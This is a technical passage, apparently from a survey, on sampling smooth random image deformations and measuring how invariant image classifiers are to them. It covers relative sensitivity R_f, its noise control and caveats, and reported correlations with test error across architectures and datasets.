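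Blurred noise and the maximum-entropy distribution divide the movement differently between broad and fine waves. Before the blur, all waves have the same variance. The blur weakens finer waves more and barely affects those much longer than σ, so the broad waves keep nearly equal variances. In the maximum-entropy distribution, the variance decreases as the waves get finer, starting from the broadest. The two samplers can therefore test different things even with the same δ, because blurred noise spreads the movement over many medium-sized waves while the maximum-entropy distribution puts more of it into the broadest ones.

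Other filters can replace the Gaussian. *Perceiving direction of deformation-based motion* describes experiments on human vision that also used filtered noise, with one map for horizontal displacement and one for vertical, to deform pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. One experiment used a low-pass filter and two used a band-pass filter, which removes the broadest waves as well as the finest. A band-pass filter could show a tester which scale of deformation affects a classifier most.

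Blurred noise does not vanish at the edge of the image. A tester can multiply the field by a window that falls smoothly to zero there, but the window adds a term to the field's gradient, and a window that falls too steeply can cause folds.

### Waves applied in small steps

Stojanoski and Cusack (2014) developed a sampler for vision research, where experimenters need pictures that people can't recognise but still resemble the originals in simple visual properties. The sampler adds a few broad cosine waves with random amplitudes and phases, scales the sum down to a small displacement, and applies that displacement repeatedly.

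Applying many small steps in a row allows much larger deformations without folds. For example, a wave 100 pixels long that moves content by up to 80 pixels has a steepest slope of 2π × 80/100, or about 5, so applying it all at once folds the picture badly. If it is divided into 20 steps of 4 pixels, each step has a slope of at most about 0.25 and a smooth inverse. Undoing the steps in reverse order undoes the whole deformation, so it has a smooth inverse too.

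*Robust encoding of natural stimuli by neuronal response sequences* used the published function with 20 steps and a maximum distortion of 80 to make stimuli for recordings from monkey visual cortex. According to the paper, the distorted images lose their higher-order meaning but keep the basic grouping of shapes. *The large-scale organization of shape processing in the ventral and dorsal pathways* used the same function with zero, one, two, four and eight steps to make five increasingly distorted versions of each of 320 greyscale pictures of tools and other objects. Each participant saw only one version of each picture, so recognising an easy version could not help with a hard one.

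These settings are unsuitable for an invariance test. If a person can no longer see a hammer in the picture, a classifier that no longer labels it "hammer" is not wrong. An invariance test would have to stop after the first few steps, and the tester would need evidence that people still recognise the objects.

The number of steps can also affect the result, because if the software recomputes the picture at every step, each bilinear interpolation blurs it a little. Over 20 steps with displacements by random fractions of a pixel, the total blur is roughly that of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.8 pixels. A network might respond to this blur instead of to the deformation. Combining the 20 displacements into one field and interpolating the picture only once prevents the blur from accumulating.

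### Random velocity fields

If the number of steps grows and each step shrinks in proportion, the repeated displacement becomes a flow. The sampler draws a random smooth velocity field v, and every point of the picture drifts along it for one unit of time. If φ(s, t) is the position at time t of the point that started at s, then

dφ/dt = v(φ), with φ(s, 0) = s,

and φ(s, 1) is the deformation. Two points that start apart can never meet. If they did, they would have the same velocity at the meeting point, and running time backwards would take both along the same path to the same starting place. The flow along −v is therefore the exact inverse. Software needs this inverse anyway, because it fills each new pixel by tracing it back to its origin.

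A one-dimensional example shows how the flow differs from a single displacement. Let the velocity point towards a fixed point, with speed g times the distance from it. Used as a displacement, this field multiplies the distance by 1 − g. This factor is negative for g above 1, so points cross to the other side of the fixed point and the line folds. The flow multiplies the distance by e^(−g), which is positive for every g.

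Following every pixel through hundreds of tiny steps is slow. The usual shortcut, called scaling and squaring, doubles the deformation at each step:

1. Divide v by 2^K, with K large enough that no point moves by more than about half a pixel. Call the resulting displacement d(s).
2. Replace d(s) by d(s) + d(s + d(s)). This applies the current deformation twice, because the second term is the displacement at the place where the first one leads.
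3. Carry out step 2 a total of K times.

If the fastest point would cover 8 pixels at its starting speed, K = 4 gives a first displacement of half a pixel, and four doublings replace 16 small steps. The software runs the same procedure on −v to get the field for tracing pixels back.

The guarantee against folds holds for the exact flow, and a computer only approximates it. The first small displacement is a straight line where the true path may curve. In the example above with g = 3 and K = 5, the procedure multiplies distances by about 0.043 instead of the exact 0.050. The software also stores d only at the pixels, so it has to interpolate whenever s + d(s) falls between them, and later doublings magnify the errors. Where the flow squeezes content strongly, the error can exceed the distance between neighbouring points and swap their order, which creates a fold. A tester can look for such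 places by computing

(1 + ∂_u d_u)(1 + ∂_v d_v) − (∂_v d_u)(∂_u d_v)

at every pixel, the factor by which the deformation changes area. A negative value means that the picture has turned over there.

Even a correct flow can destroy information. At g = 3, it squeezes content 20 pixels wide into a single pixel. That content cannot be recovered from the deformed image, even though the deformation has a smooth mathematical inverse. Displacement or compression must therefore still be limited.

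The tester could use the maximum-entropy sine waves as velocities instead of displacements. The edges would stay fixed, and the tester could exceed the usual limit on δ without causing folds. But the displacement would no longer be Gaussian or have maximum entropy, and the formula for δ would hold only for weak deformations. For stronger ones, the tester would have to measure δ on a sample of deformations.

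### Distributions learned from aligned pictures

In *Dreaming More Data*, Hauberg, Freifeld and colleagues (2015) estimated how pictures of the same class differ and sampled new deformations from the estimated distribution. They used these to create more training pictures, but the same distribution could supply deformations for a test. They learned a separate distribution for each class because a rotation that is harmless for most digits can turn a 6 into a 9.

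Hauberg and colleagues represent a deformation by a velocity field on a grid of triangles. The velocity varies linearly inside each triangle, is continuous across the boundaries and is zero along the edge of the picture. The grid has 25 corners away from the edge, each with a horizontal and a vertical velocity, so 50 numbers describe the deformation. The researchers rejected a separate displacement for every pixel because it would be too flexible and require many more pairs of pictures.

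They started with 500 pictures of each digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and linked each picture to the five most similar pictures of the same digit. For each linked pair, they searched for the deformation that turns one picture into the other. A deformation scores well if the deformed picture matches its target pixel by pixel and the velocity field is smooth. The search makes small random changes to the 50 numbers, keeps every change that improves the score and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse. This produced about 2,940 deformations per digit.

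Each pair counts in both directions, so the average velocity is zero. Hauberg and colleagues then fitted a 50-dimensional Gaussian to the velocities of each class. Its covariance matrix records which movements tend to occur together. The largest component of variation bends the tail of the stroke up or down for the digit 2 and moves the crossing point for the digit 8. To make a new picture, the sampler draws a velocity field from the Gaussian for a class, integrates it, and applies the deformation to a randomly chosen training picture of that class.

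Training on these pictures worked better than training on InfiMNIST, an extensive set of handcrafted variations that includes shifts, rotations, stretches and random perturbations. A network without convolutions misclassified 0.58% of the test digits, compared with 0.89% for InfiMNIST and 1.42% for the original training set. With only 500 original pictures per class, the error rates were 1.06% for the learned deformations and 2.59% for the handcrafted ones. The results for a convolutional network were much closer, at 0.44% and 0.49% with all the training pictures. Hauberg and colleagues could not reproduce the convolutional results that others had reported for InfiMNIST, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

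Lower test error is indirect evidence that the learned deformations resemble the way people's handwriting varies. But their distribution also depends on how the images were aligned. Hauberg and colleagues aligned only close neighbours, which probably understates the variation between people with very different handwriting. The preference for smooth velocities affects every alignment. And because a smooth deformation cannot close an open loop, alignment fails when one 2 has a loop in its tail and the other does not.

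The method's main limitation is that it requires pictures that can be aligned. Aligning digits is feasible, and Hauberg and colleagues point out that aligning medical scans is routine. But two photographs of dogs in different poses, with different backgrounds, have no obvious point-by-point match.

*Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) extends Augerino, a framework that learns invariances from training data, so that each class has its own distribution of transformations. This can help in training, but a tester should not take the distributions from the classifier being tested, because they would consist of changes that classifier had already adapted to.

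### The samplers compared

| Sampler | Parameters | Frequency content | Edge of the picture | Guarantee against folds | Needs data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | Temperature T, cut-off c | Variance falls as 1/(i² + j²), zero above c | Fixed | None, but folds are rare at low T | No |
| Control points with spline | Grid spacing, largest move | Broad waves, limited by grid spacing | Free | None, but folds are rare if moves are small compared with the spacing | No |
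| Blurred noise | Blur σ, multiplier α | Nearly equal variance for broad waves, gradual fall for fine ones | Free, unless the tester adds a window | None, but folds are rare if δ is much smaller than σ | No |
| Repeated waves | Set of waves, total distortion, number of steps | A few broad waves, with finer detail after many steps | Free | Yes, if every step is free of folds | No |
| Random velocity | Velocity distribution, number of doublings K | Set by the velocity, with finer detail in strong flows | Fixed if the velocity is zero there | Yes for the exact flow, not for its approximation | No |
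| Learned from pairs | Triangle grid, smoothness preference, choice of pairs | Set by the class, limited by the grid | Fixed | Same as for random velocity | Yes, with class labels |

For small displacements, it hardly matters whether a sampler draws a displacement or a velocity, because the two give nearly the same deformation. The edges and the frequency content matter however strong the deformation is. A tester comparing two samplers should at least match δ and also report the gradient, since the same δ can come from a gentle bend across the whole picture or from many small wiggles.

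### The objection that random deformations are unnatural

Deformations drawn from the maximum-entropy distribution, or from any other sampler here that isn't trained on images, need not resemble natural variation. When a dog turns its head, the skull keeps its shape, the neck bends, and one ear may disappear from view. A random smooth field bends the skull as readily as the neck. It can't hide the ear, because a deformation that has no folds and keeps the frame fixed maps every point of the original to a point in the new image. It also makes door frames and horizons slightly wavy. A network that reacts strongly to a wavy door frame may still be reliable on ordinary photographs of doors.

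Ruderman and colleagues accept that their deformations are artificial, but defend them as varied, easy to control, and a reasonable first approximation to natural ones. They also think a person would probably give the deformed pictures the same labels as the originals. This is plausible when the displacements are small, but they did not measure it.

A stronger defence is that not depending on the data makes experiments easy to repeat. Anyone who knows T, c and the size of the picture can draw from the same maximum-entropy distribution, and Petrini and colleagues have published a software library that does this. The tester can change the strength of the deformations while keeping the shape of the distribution fixed, and can use the same deformations on digits, animals and medical scans.

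A learned distribution is also reproducible once it is published, so reproducibility alone doesn't favour the artificial samplers. Hauberg and colleagues put their code and augmented pictures online, and a 50 × 50 covariance matrix for each digit is a small file. The artificial samplers have a clearer advantage in control and in range, because they work on photographs that nobody can align.

When a tester only wants to compare two networks, the objection matters if the choice of sampler changes which one ranks higher. The tester can check this by repeating the comparison with deformations generated from, say, control points instead of sine waves.

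## Turning sampled deformations into a measure of invariance

Comparing two networks on sampled deformations requires a number that means the same thing for both. Petrini and colleagues get one by measuring how much deforming an image changes a network's output, then comparing that with the changes from replacing the image with a different one and from adding random noise.

### The scale of the output

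The average of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² over pictures and deformations is not a sufficient measure of invariance on its own, because it depends on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying all ten of a classifier's scores by 3 leaves every picture's label unchanged but makes the squared change nine times as large. Two equally accurate networks can end up with scores on quite different scales, because the usual training objective, cross-entropy, keeps improving as the score of the correct class gets further ahead of the others. For inner layers, the average also depends on the layer's size, since a layer with 2,000 values has more squares to sum than one with 200.

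Deformation sensitivity removes the scale by dividing by the difference between the outputs for two different test pictures, x and z:

D_f = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x) − f(z)‖²⟩.

The angle brackets stand for either the mean or the median. A factor that multiplies all the scores cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. When D_f = 1, deforming a picture changes the output as much as replacing it with another picture. If the mean is used, the denominator is twice the total variance of the output over the test set, so when D_f = 0.02, the mean squared change is 4% of that variance.

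The division also prevents a classifier that gives every picture the same output from looking perfectly invariant. Its raw change is zero, but its D_f is 0/0, which is undefined.

The denominator of D_f depends on the test set, so values from different datasets are hard to compare. Photographs of ten very different kinds of object probably spread a network's outputs more widely than photographs of ten breeds of dog, which would lower D_f even if the response to deformations were the same.

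The same normalisation works for transformations other than smooth deformations. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) applies it to artificial data containing a few informative symbols with blanks between them. One transformation moves the symbols slightly, and another replaces groups of symbols with synonyms, which are different groups that leave the label unchanged. Dividing the network's response to each transformation by the difference in its response between unrelated inputs puts both on the same scale.

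### Noise of matched size

A low D_f does not show that a network is insensitive to deformations in particular, because it may respond weakly to any small change in the pixels. To separate the two cases, Petrini and colleagues also add a random noise image η and measure

G_f = ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x) − f(z)‖²⟩,

and then take the ratio

R_f = D_f / G_f = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩.

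The difference between unrelated pictures cancels, so R_f doesn't depend on the scale of the output or the spread of the test set's outputs. R_f also removes the network's general sensitivity to small pixel changes. Petrini and colleagues named R_f "relative stability", although a low value means high stability. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues use the clearer name "relative sensitivity" in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training* (2022).

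The strength of the noise matters a great deal. For weak noise, the output change is roughly proportional to the noise, so G_f grows with the square of the noise's length ‖η‖. Doubling the noise would then quadruple G_f and cut R_f to a quarter without any change in the network. Petrini and colleagues therefore fix the length at the average pixel change that the deformations make,

r = ⟨‖τx − x‖⟩,

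and draw η uniformly from the sphere of radius r, the set of all noise images whose squared pixel values sum to r². An easy way to do this is to draw an independent Gaussian number for each of the d pixel values and rescale the whole list to length r. The rescaling makes little difference for large pictures. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, Gaussian noise of standard deviation r/√d already has a length within a percent or two of r in most draws.

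The radius is the same for the whole test set, so every image gets noise of the same length, even though a deformation changes a picture of grass far more than a picture of clear sky. The noise therefore matches the deformations only on average, and the ratio for a single image is not very informative.

A program that outputs the picture unchanged is a useful reference point. Its R_f is exactly 1 if all the brackets are medians, because the median of the squared pixel changes is the square of their median. With means, R_f is somewhat higher. For example, it is 1.25 if the standard deviation of the pixel changes is half their mean.

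For small changes there is also a geometric reading. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the pixels, ‖J‖² the sum of its squared entries, and t a vector of length 1 in the direction in which a deformation moves the picture. Noise spreads evenly over all d directions, so its mean squared effect is r²‖J‖²/d, while a deformation of the same length has the effect r²‖Jt‖². Ignoring differences between pictures, this gives

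R_f ≈ d · ‖Jt‖² / ‖J‖².

R_f is thus below 1 if the output changes more slowly along deformations than along an average direction in pixel space. The formula is only approximate at the strengths used in experiments. Petrini and colleagues found that the proportionality starts to fail once the noise reaches a length of about 1 in their pixel units, and Tomasini and colleagues describe the matched noise as large.

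### The measurement protocol

For one trained network, the measurement runs as follows.

1. Choose a cut-off c and a displacement size δ, and compute the temperature T from them.
2. Take 500 test pictures. Deform each with a random field, and record the pixel change ‖τx − x‖ and the squared output change.
3. Set r to the median pixel change. Add noise of length r to the original pictures and record the squared output change.
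4. Record the squared output difference for pairs of different test pictures.
5. Take the median of each set of squared changes, and form D_f, G_f and R_f.
6. Repeat the measurement on separately trained copies of the network, and average the logarithms of the results.

For most measurements, Petrini and colleagues used 16 copies of the network per point, each with different random starting parameters and a different subset of the training data. To compare many architectures, they trained five copies of each from different starting parameters. On ImageNet, they measured only one trained network per architecture.

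**Displacement size.** The standard value is δ = 1 pixel because much smaller displacements make R_f depend on the interpolation method and much larger ones introduce folds. At the same cut-off, however, a one-pixel displacement stretches an image 32 pixels wide seven times as much as one 224 pixels wide. A tester comparing datasets can avoid this difference by setting δ to a fixed fraction of the image width.

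**Medians and means.** Petrini and colleagues prefer medians because they better reflect typical values, and report that their conclusions also hold with means. Tomasini and colleagues define all three measures with means. The median and mean can differ widely if a few pictures produce much larger changes than the rest. Suppose the squared change is 0.4 for 95 of 100 deformed pictures and 40 for the other five. The median is 0.4 and the mean is 2.38. The median does not reflect the large changes in those five pictures, which may be the ones that matter most to a user. However, the median is easy to estimate. With 500 independent draws, the sample median will usually lie between the 46th and 54th percentiles of the true distribution.

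**Averaging logarithms.** R_f can differ between networks by factors of ten or more, so an ordinary average over copies would give most weight to the largest values. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which for two copies with R_f of 0.02 and 0.08 is 0.04. Unlike an ordinary average, the geometric mean also keeps the three measures consistent, because the geometric mean of D_f divided by that of G_f is exactly the geometric mean of R_f.

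To find out what training changes, networks must also be measured before training, and batch normalisation makes this difficult. Batch normalisation is a step in many networks that rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and variance. During training, it computes the mean and variance from the current batch of pictures and keeps a running record of them, which the finished network uses to classify new pictures. In an untrained network, the record still holds its starting values, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Using these would amount to removing the step, and signals would no longer pass properly through a deep network. Petrini and colleagues therefore let batch normalisation use the current batch in untrained networks, and run everything else as they would for a finished network.

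With this setting, the output for a picture depends on the other pictures in its batch. A batch of noisy pictures has a different mean and variance from a batch of the originals, so part of the measured change may come from the rescaling. A tester could avoid this by computing the mean and variance on the original pictures and reusing them for the deformed and noisy versions.

### An invented example

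Suppose that a network's median squared output change is 0.4 under deformation and 8 under matched noise, and that the median squared difference between the outputs for different pictures is 20. These numbers are invented. They give

D_f = 0.4/20 = 0.02, G_f = 8/20 = 0.4, R_f = 0.02/0.4 = 0.05.

Deforming a picture produces 2% of the squared change in output that swapping in another picture does, and noise of the same size as the deformation produces 40%. The network is therefore 20 times as sensitive to noise as to deformations when measured by squared change, or about 4.5 times when measured by distance. If all the scores were three times as large, the squared changes from deformation, noise and swapping would be 3.6, 72 and 180, but the 2%, the 40% and the factor of 20 would stay the same.

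### What a low ratio can mean

R_f falls if a network responds less to deformations, but also if it responds more to noise. The next table compares the network from the example with three invented alternatives that all have a lower R_f.

| Network | D_f | G_f | R_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Half the response to deformations | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| Twice the response to noise | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.025 |
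| Twice the response to deformations, 2.5 times the response to noise | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

Only the network in the second row has become more invariant to deformations in the ordinary sense. The network in the last row is twice as sensitive to them as the original but still has a lower R_f. Readers who see only R_f cannot tell these cases apart, so a report of R_f should always include D_f and G_f.

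Petrini and colleagues found that noise sensitivity, G_f, rose with the size of the training set in all their experiments, while deformation sensitivity, D_f, could rise or fall. They take this as a reason to use the ratio D_f/G_f. They argue that a good classifier has to change its output steeply near the boundaries between classes, which makes it more sensitive to small perturbations in general. D_f then reflects both this steepness and the response to deformations, and dividing by G_f separates the two.

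This argument is reasonable if the aim is to explain why some networks classify better than others, but much weaker if the aim is to find out how a classifier will behave on deformed pictures. Dividing by the response to noise doesn't help with that second aim. Faint noise should not change a picture's label either, yet a network can improve its R_f by becoming more sensitive to it.

The two sensitivities are not independent. Tomasini and colleagues show in simplified networks that averaging over neighbouring positions can lower the response to deformations and raise the response to noise at the same time. Both effects reduce R_f, so a fall in R_f can overstate the gain in invariance.

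The result also depends on the kind of noise. Noise drawn independently for each pixel contains fine and coarse patterns in equal strength, and a network that reacts mainly to fine patterns may have a high G_f for that reason alone. Repeating the measurement with blurred noise of the same length would show how much the ratio depends on the choice of noise.

### Cosine distance

Ruderman and colleagues used a measure close to D_f for the layers of a network. The cosine distance between two lists of numbers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. With r(x) as the values in a layer, their normalised cosine distance is

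d_cos(r(x), r(τx)) / median of d_cos(r(x), r(y)),

where y is a different picture. They averaged it over 128 pictures, took the median over all 8,128 possible pairs, and repeated the experiment with five sets of random starting parameters.

When two representations are rescaled to length 1, the squared distance between them is exactly twice their cosine distance. The measure is therefore D_f for rescaled representations, with a mean in the numerator and a median in the denominator. It does not detect changes in length. If a deformation halved every value in a layer, the cosine distance would be zero, even though later layers might respond differently to the weaker signal. This was probably a minor problem in the networks Ruderman and colleagues tested, since they got qualitatively similar results with ordinary distance.

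They had no noise control, so a low value could mean that the network responds weakly to small changes of every kind. But they also computed the measure on the input pixels, which shows how much the deformation changes the picture before the network processes it.

### Changed labels and accuracy

The share of deformed pictures whose label changes is easier to interpret than any of these ratios, and it is closer to what a user cares about. However, it misses changes that stop short of a class boundary, so two networks with no label changes in 500 pictures may differ greatly in how close they came to one. A classifier that gives every picture the same label also gets a perfect result. The measure is imprecise when label changes are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a tester expects five changes in 500 pictures but could easily see three or seven.

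Accuracy on deformed pictures avoids that last defect because it compares the network's labels with the true ones. It relies on the deformation leaving the true label unchanged, and it can hide label changes that cancel out. For example, a network might classify 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly. After deformation, 40 of these become wrong, 20 of the other 100 become right, and 15 move from one wrong label to another. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, but 7.5% of the labels have changed.

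### The Lie derivative

Instead of applying deformations of a chosen size, one can measure how fast the output starts to change as a transformation sets in. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, do this for shifts, rotations and other simple transformations. Let x_t be the picture after, say, a rotation by the angle t. For a classifier, the Lie derivative is

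ℒf(x) = d/dt f(x_t) at t = 0.

When a picture is rotated, the values in an inner layer that still has the form of an image should rotate with it. To test this property, called equivariance, the software rotates the layer's values back before comparing them. Gruver and colleagues average ‖ℒf(x)‖² over pictures, divide by the number of outputs, and call the result the local equivariance error. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) builds further measures on this error to test whether a network works independently of its input's sampling rate.

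The main advantage of a derivative is that it splits by layer. If layer g follows layer h, the chain rule gives

ℒ(g∘h)(x) = (ℒg)(h(x)) + dg · (ℒh)(x),

where dg is the matrix of slopes of g. The first term is the error that g introduces, and the second is the error from h after g has amplified or weakened it. Applied repeatedly, the rule expresses each layer's contribution as a change in the final output, which puts all the layers on one scale. The contributions can partly cancel, so their sizes may add up to more than the total.

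Methods that test each layer separately must normalise for layer size. Gruver and colleagues tried dividing such a measure either by the number of values in the layer or by the square root of that number, and the two options led to radically different conclusions about which layers were responsible. Comparing raw output changes between layers under random deformations would raise the same problem.

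Tests that shift an image by whole pixels miss errors caused by aliasing. Many layers apply a simple function to each value separately, such as setting negative values to zero. This step can create finer detail than the grid can hold, which then appears as false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing. Shifting the grid by whole pixels gives the same result whether it is done before or after this step, so the error only becomes visible when content moves by part of a pixel. Smooth random deformations should reveal this error because they move most points by fractional amounts.

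The Lie derivative can mislead because it describes only the start of the response. An output that stays flat for the first 0.3 pixels of displacement and then jumps has a derivative of zero. Conversely, an output that ripples by 0.01 up and down every 0.05 pixels has a slope that reaches about 1.3 per pixel, although it never moves by more than 0.02 in total. The derivative also depends on the interpolation between pixels. Gruver and colleagues checked their results against two measures that use displacements of up to 10 pixels, on the same 410 networks, and found similar trends. This is good evidence that the derivative ranks networks sensibly for simple transformations, but they did not test random smooth fields.

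The outputs are probabilities rather than scores, which also affects the result. With two classes, a fall in the score gap from 10 to 8 changes the probability by about 0.0003, while a fall from 1 to −1 changes it by 0.46. A very confident network can therefore look insensitive even if its scores change a lot. Multiplying all the scores by 3 would change the local equivariance error without changing any label.

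| Measure | Independent of the scale of the scores | Noise control | Needs true labels | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformation sensitivity D_f | Yes | No | No | Whether the insensitivity is specific to deformations |
| Relative sensitivity R_f | Yes | Yes | No | Whether a low value comes from D_f or G_f |
| Normalised cosine distance | Yes | No | No | Changes in the length of the representation |
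| Share of changed labels | Yes | No | No | Changes that do not cross a class boundary |
| Accuracy on deformed pictures | Yes | No | Yes | Label changes that cancel out |
| Local equivariance error | No | No | No | The response beyond very small displacements |

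## What the measurements show across networks

In the best image classifiers of 2021, training lowered the relative sensitivity R_f from about 1 to between 0.01 and 0.1, so the trained networks responded far less to smooth deformations than to noise of the same size. Petrini and colleagues also found that R_f tracked the test error very closely across 15 architectures trained on the same pictures. The relation is looser on other datasets, and it doesn't show that lowering a network's R_f would make it classify better.

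### Before and after training

The main measurements compare two families of convolutional networks, ResNet (2016) and EfficientNet (2019). Both have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output. EfficientNets are designed to reach high accuracy with fewer parameters. Petrini and colleagues used ResNet18 and EfficientNetB0 for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes), and the larger ResNet101 and EfficientNetB2 for ImageNet. They set the displacement to one pixel and tried three cut-offs on each dataset, from c = 3 to 15 for the three datasets of small pictures and from c = 3 to 30 for ImageNet.

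Before training, R_f was close to 1 on all four datasets, so a network with random parameters reacts to a smooth deformation about as strongly as to noise of the same size. After training, R_f was generally between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the squared change from noise is 100 times that from deformations. In their abstract, Petrini and colleagues say the fall is "several decades" (factors of ten), but a fall from 1 to this range is only one or two.

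An architecture's stability to deformations before training does not seem to predict how well it classifies after training. Bietti and Mairal's proof that certain convolutional networks are stable to deformations even with random parameters might suggest that good architectures start with an advantage, but the untrained ResNets and EfficientNets had no relative stability at all and still classified well once trained.

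Training does not lower R_f in every network. Petrini and colleagues also tested a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 64 units. Each unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer, so the design does not encode which pixels are neighbours. The network's R_f started near 1 and rose when they trained it on the full datasets. LeNet, a convolutional network from 1989 with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, did only slightly better. Its R_f fell to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 but stayed above 1 on the other datasets.

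In his later thesis, Petrini reports a related result for shallow fully connected networks. One can train such a network so that its first layer adapts to the data, or in a "lazy" way, in which the parameters, and so the first layer's patterns, hardly change. Adapting made the networks less invariant to deformations, and the lazy version often classified images better.

### More training pictures

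To see how much data this takes, Petrini and colleagues trained new copies of the networks on random subsets of P pictures. They kept the number of parameter updates the same for every P, so that networks with more data did not also train for longer. On CIFAR-10, R_f began to fall at around P = 1,000 and kept falling up to the full 50,000 pictures. For ResNets, R_f fell roughly as 1/P over part of the range, on MNIST and FashionMNIST as well as CIFAR-10. EfficientNets improved less with more data and showed no clear 1/P pattern. In the fully connected network, R_f changed so little with P that bringing it below 1 would apparently take an enormous training set.

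The stripe model, a simple artificial problem, also produces a 1/P law. Each data point has many coordinates, but only one determines its class, and the two classes alternate in stripes along that coordinate. A network with one hidden layer learns to rely on the informative coordinate, but because its sample is finite, it also keeps random weights of relative size 1/√P on the others. Here R_f is the network's response to noise in the uninformative coordinates divided by its response to noise in all of them. Squaring the leftover weights gives R_f ∝ 1/P, and Petrini and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 30 coordinates.

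They suggest that ResNets learn to ignore deformations at a rate set by the same sampling error. That is possible, but many processes could give a slope of −1 over a limited range, and the EfficientNets don't show that slope. Part of the fall comes from the growing response to noise, since the response to deformations did not always shrink.

### Fifteen architectures on CIFAR-10

In their central experiment, Petrini and colleagues tested whether R_f is lower in networks that make fewer mistakes. They trained 15 architectures on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. Besides fully connected networks, LeNet, ResNets and EfficientNets, these included AlexNet (2012) and several versions of VGG (2015), which are deeper convolutional networks with 9 to 23 million parameters, compared with LeNet's 62,000. They trained for up to 250 passes through the data, kept the version of each network with the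 best validation accuracy, and measured R_f at δ = 1 and c = 3.

The correlation between the logarithm of R_f and the logarithm of the test error was 0.97. With ε for the test error, the share of test pictures that a network misclassifies, the fitted curve is

ε ≈ 0.2 √R_f.

The relation error ≈ 0.2√R_f gives an error of 20% at R_f = 1, where networks start out, 6.3% at R_f = 0.1, and 2% at R_f = 0.01. Halving the error corresponds to a fourfold reduction in R_f. The constant 0.2 applies to CIFAR-10 and these deformation settings, so it is not a reliable basis for predicting the error of networks trained on other data.

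No single design feature accounts for a low R_f. Networks with and without skip connections reached low values, as did networks of very different depths. R_f can also vary considerably within one architecture. EfficientNetB0 had much lower R_f and error when it was trained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10 than when it was trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

The two components of R_f correlate less strongly with the error than their ratio does. The next table gives each correlation and its square, which is the share of the variation in log error that a straight-line fit accounts for.

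| Measure | Correlation with test error | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative sensitivity R_f | 0.97 | 94% |
| Inverse noise sensitivity 1/G_f | 0.85 | 72% |
| Deformation sensitivity D_f | 0.62 | 38% |

The positive correlation for 1/G_f means that networks that react more strongly to noise tend to make fewer mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a network's response to noise therefore predicts its accuracy better than its response to deformations does. This fits poorly with the idea that networks classify well because they ignore deformations.

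The logarithm of R_f is the sum of the logarithms of D_f and 1/G_f, so the three coefficients limit the correlation between these two terms to about 0.2, whatever the spread of each. D_f and G_f therefore carry largely separate information about the error, and the ratio does so well because it combines them.

The sample has only fifteen networks, and several are closely related, such as the VGGs of different depths. If one treats them as independent anyway, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.91 to 0.99 for R_f, 0.60 to 0.95 for 1/G_f and 0.16 to 0.86 for D_f. The relation with R_f is clearly strong, but the other two could easily swap order with a different choice of networks.

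Correlations are usually higher across a wide range of networks than among similar ones, and this set runs from fully connected networks, with R_f around 1 or more, to EfficientNets pretrained on ImageNet. A tester can tell those two apart without R_f but might want help choosing among the better networks, for which Petrini and colleagues give no separate coefficient. The overall pattern held under changes in the displacement, the cut-off and the interpolation method.

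### Other datasets

Petrini and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more datasets. SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, here with pictures 32 pixels wide, 200 classes and 100,000 training pictures. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the test error. For CIFAR-10, the coefficient for G_f is the one for 1/G_f with its sign reversed.

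| Dataset | D_f | G_f | R_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

R_f is the best of the three measures on every dataset except SVHN, where D_f is better. But its lead over D_f is large only on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. It is 0.04 on MNIST and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet, which is negligible with this number of networks.

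CIFAR-10 is also the only dataset on which noise sensitivity tracks the error more closely than deformation sensitivity does. According to the paper's abstract, stability to deformations does not correlate strongly with performance on benchmark datasets. That fits the correlation of 0.62 on CIFAR-10, but not the 0.87 on SVHN. The researchers might well have concluded from SVHN alone that D_f was enough to predict the error.

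The Tiny ImageNet result may be the most relevant for choosing between reasonably good networks. Petrini and colleagues left out the fully connected networks and LeNet because they could not learn this task. The remaining networks cover a narrower range of quality, and the correlation is 0.74 instead of 0.97. The dataset is also different, so one can't tell how much of the drop comes from the missing networks.

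The two digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN, have similar curves of error against R_f, and FashionMNIST's curve resembles CIFAR-10's. Petrini and colleagues speculate that such a curve marks the lowest error a network with a given R_f can reach on a given kind of data. A low R_f would then be necessary for good performance but would not guarantee it. They don't derive this limit, and a single network well below the curve would refute it.

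### Whether lowering R_f would lower the error

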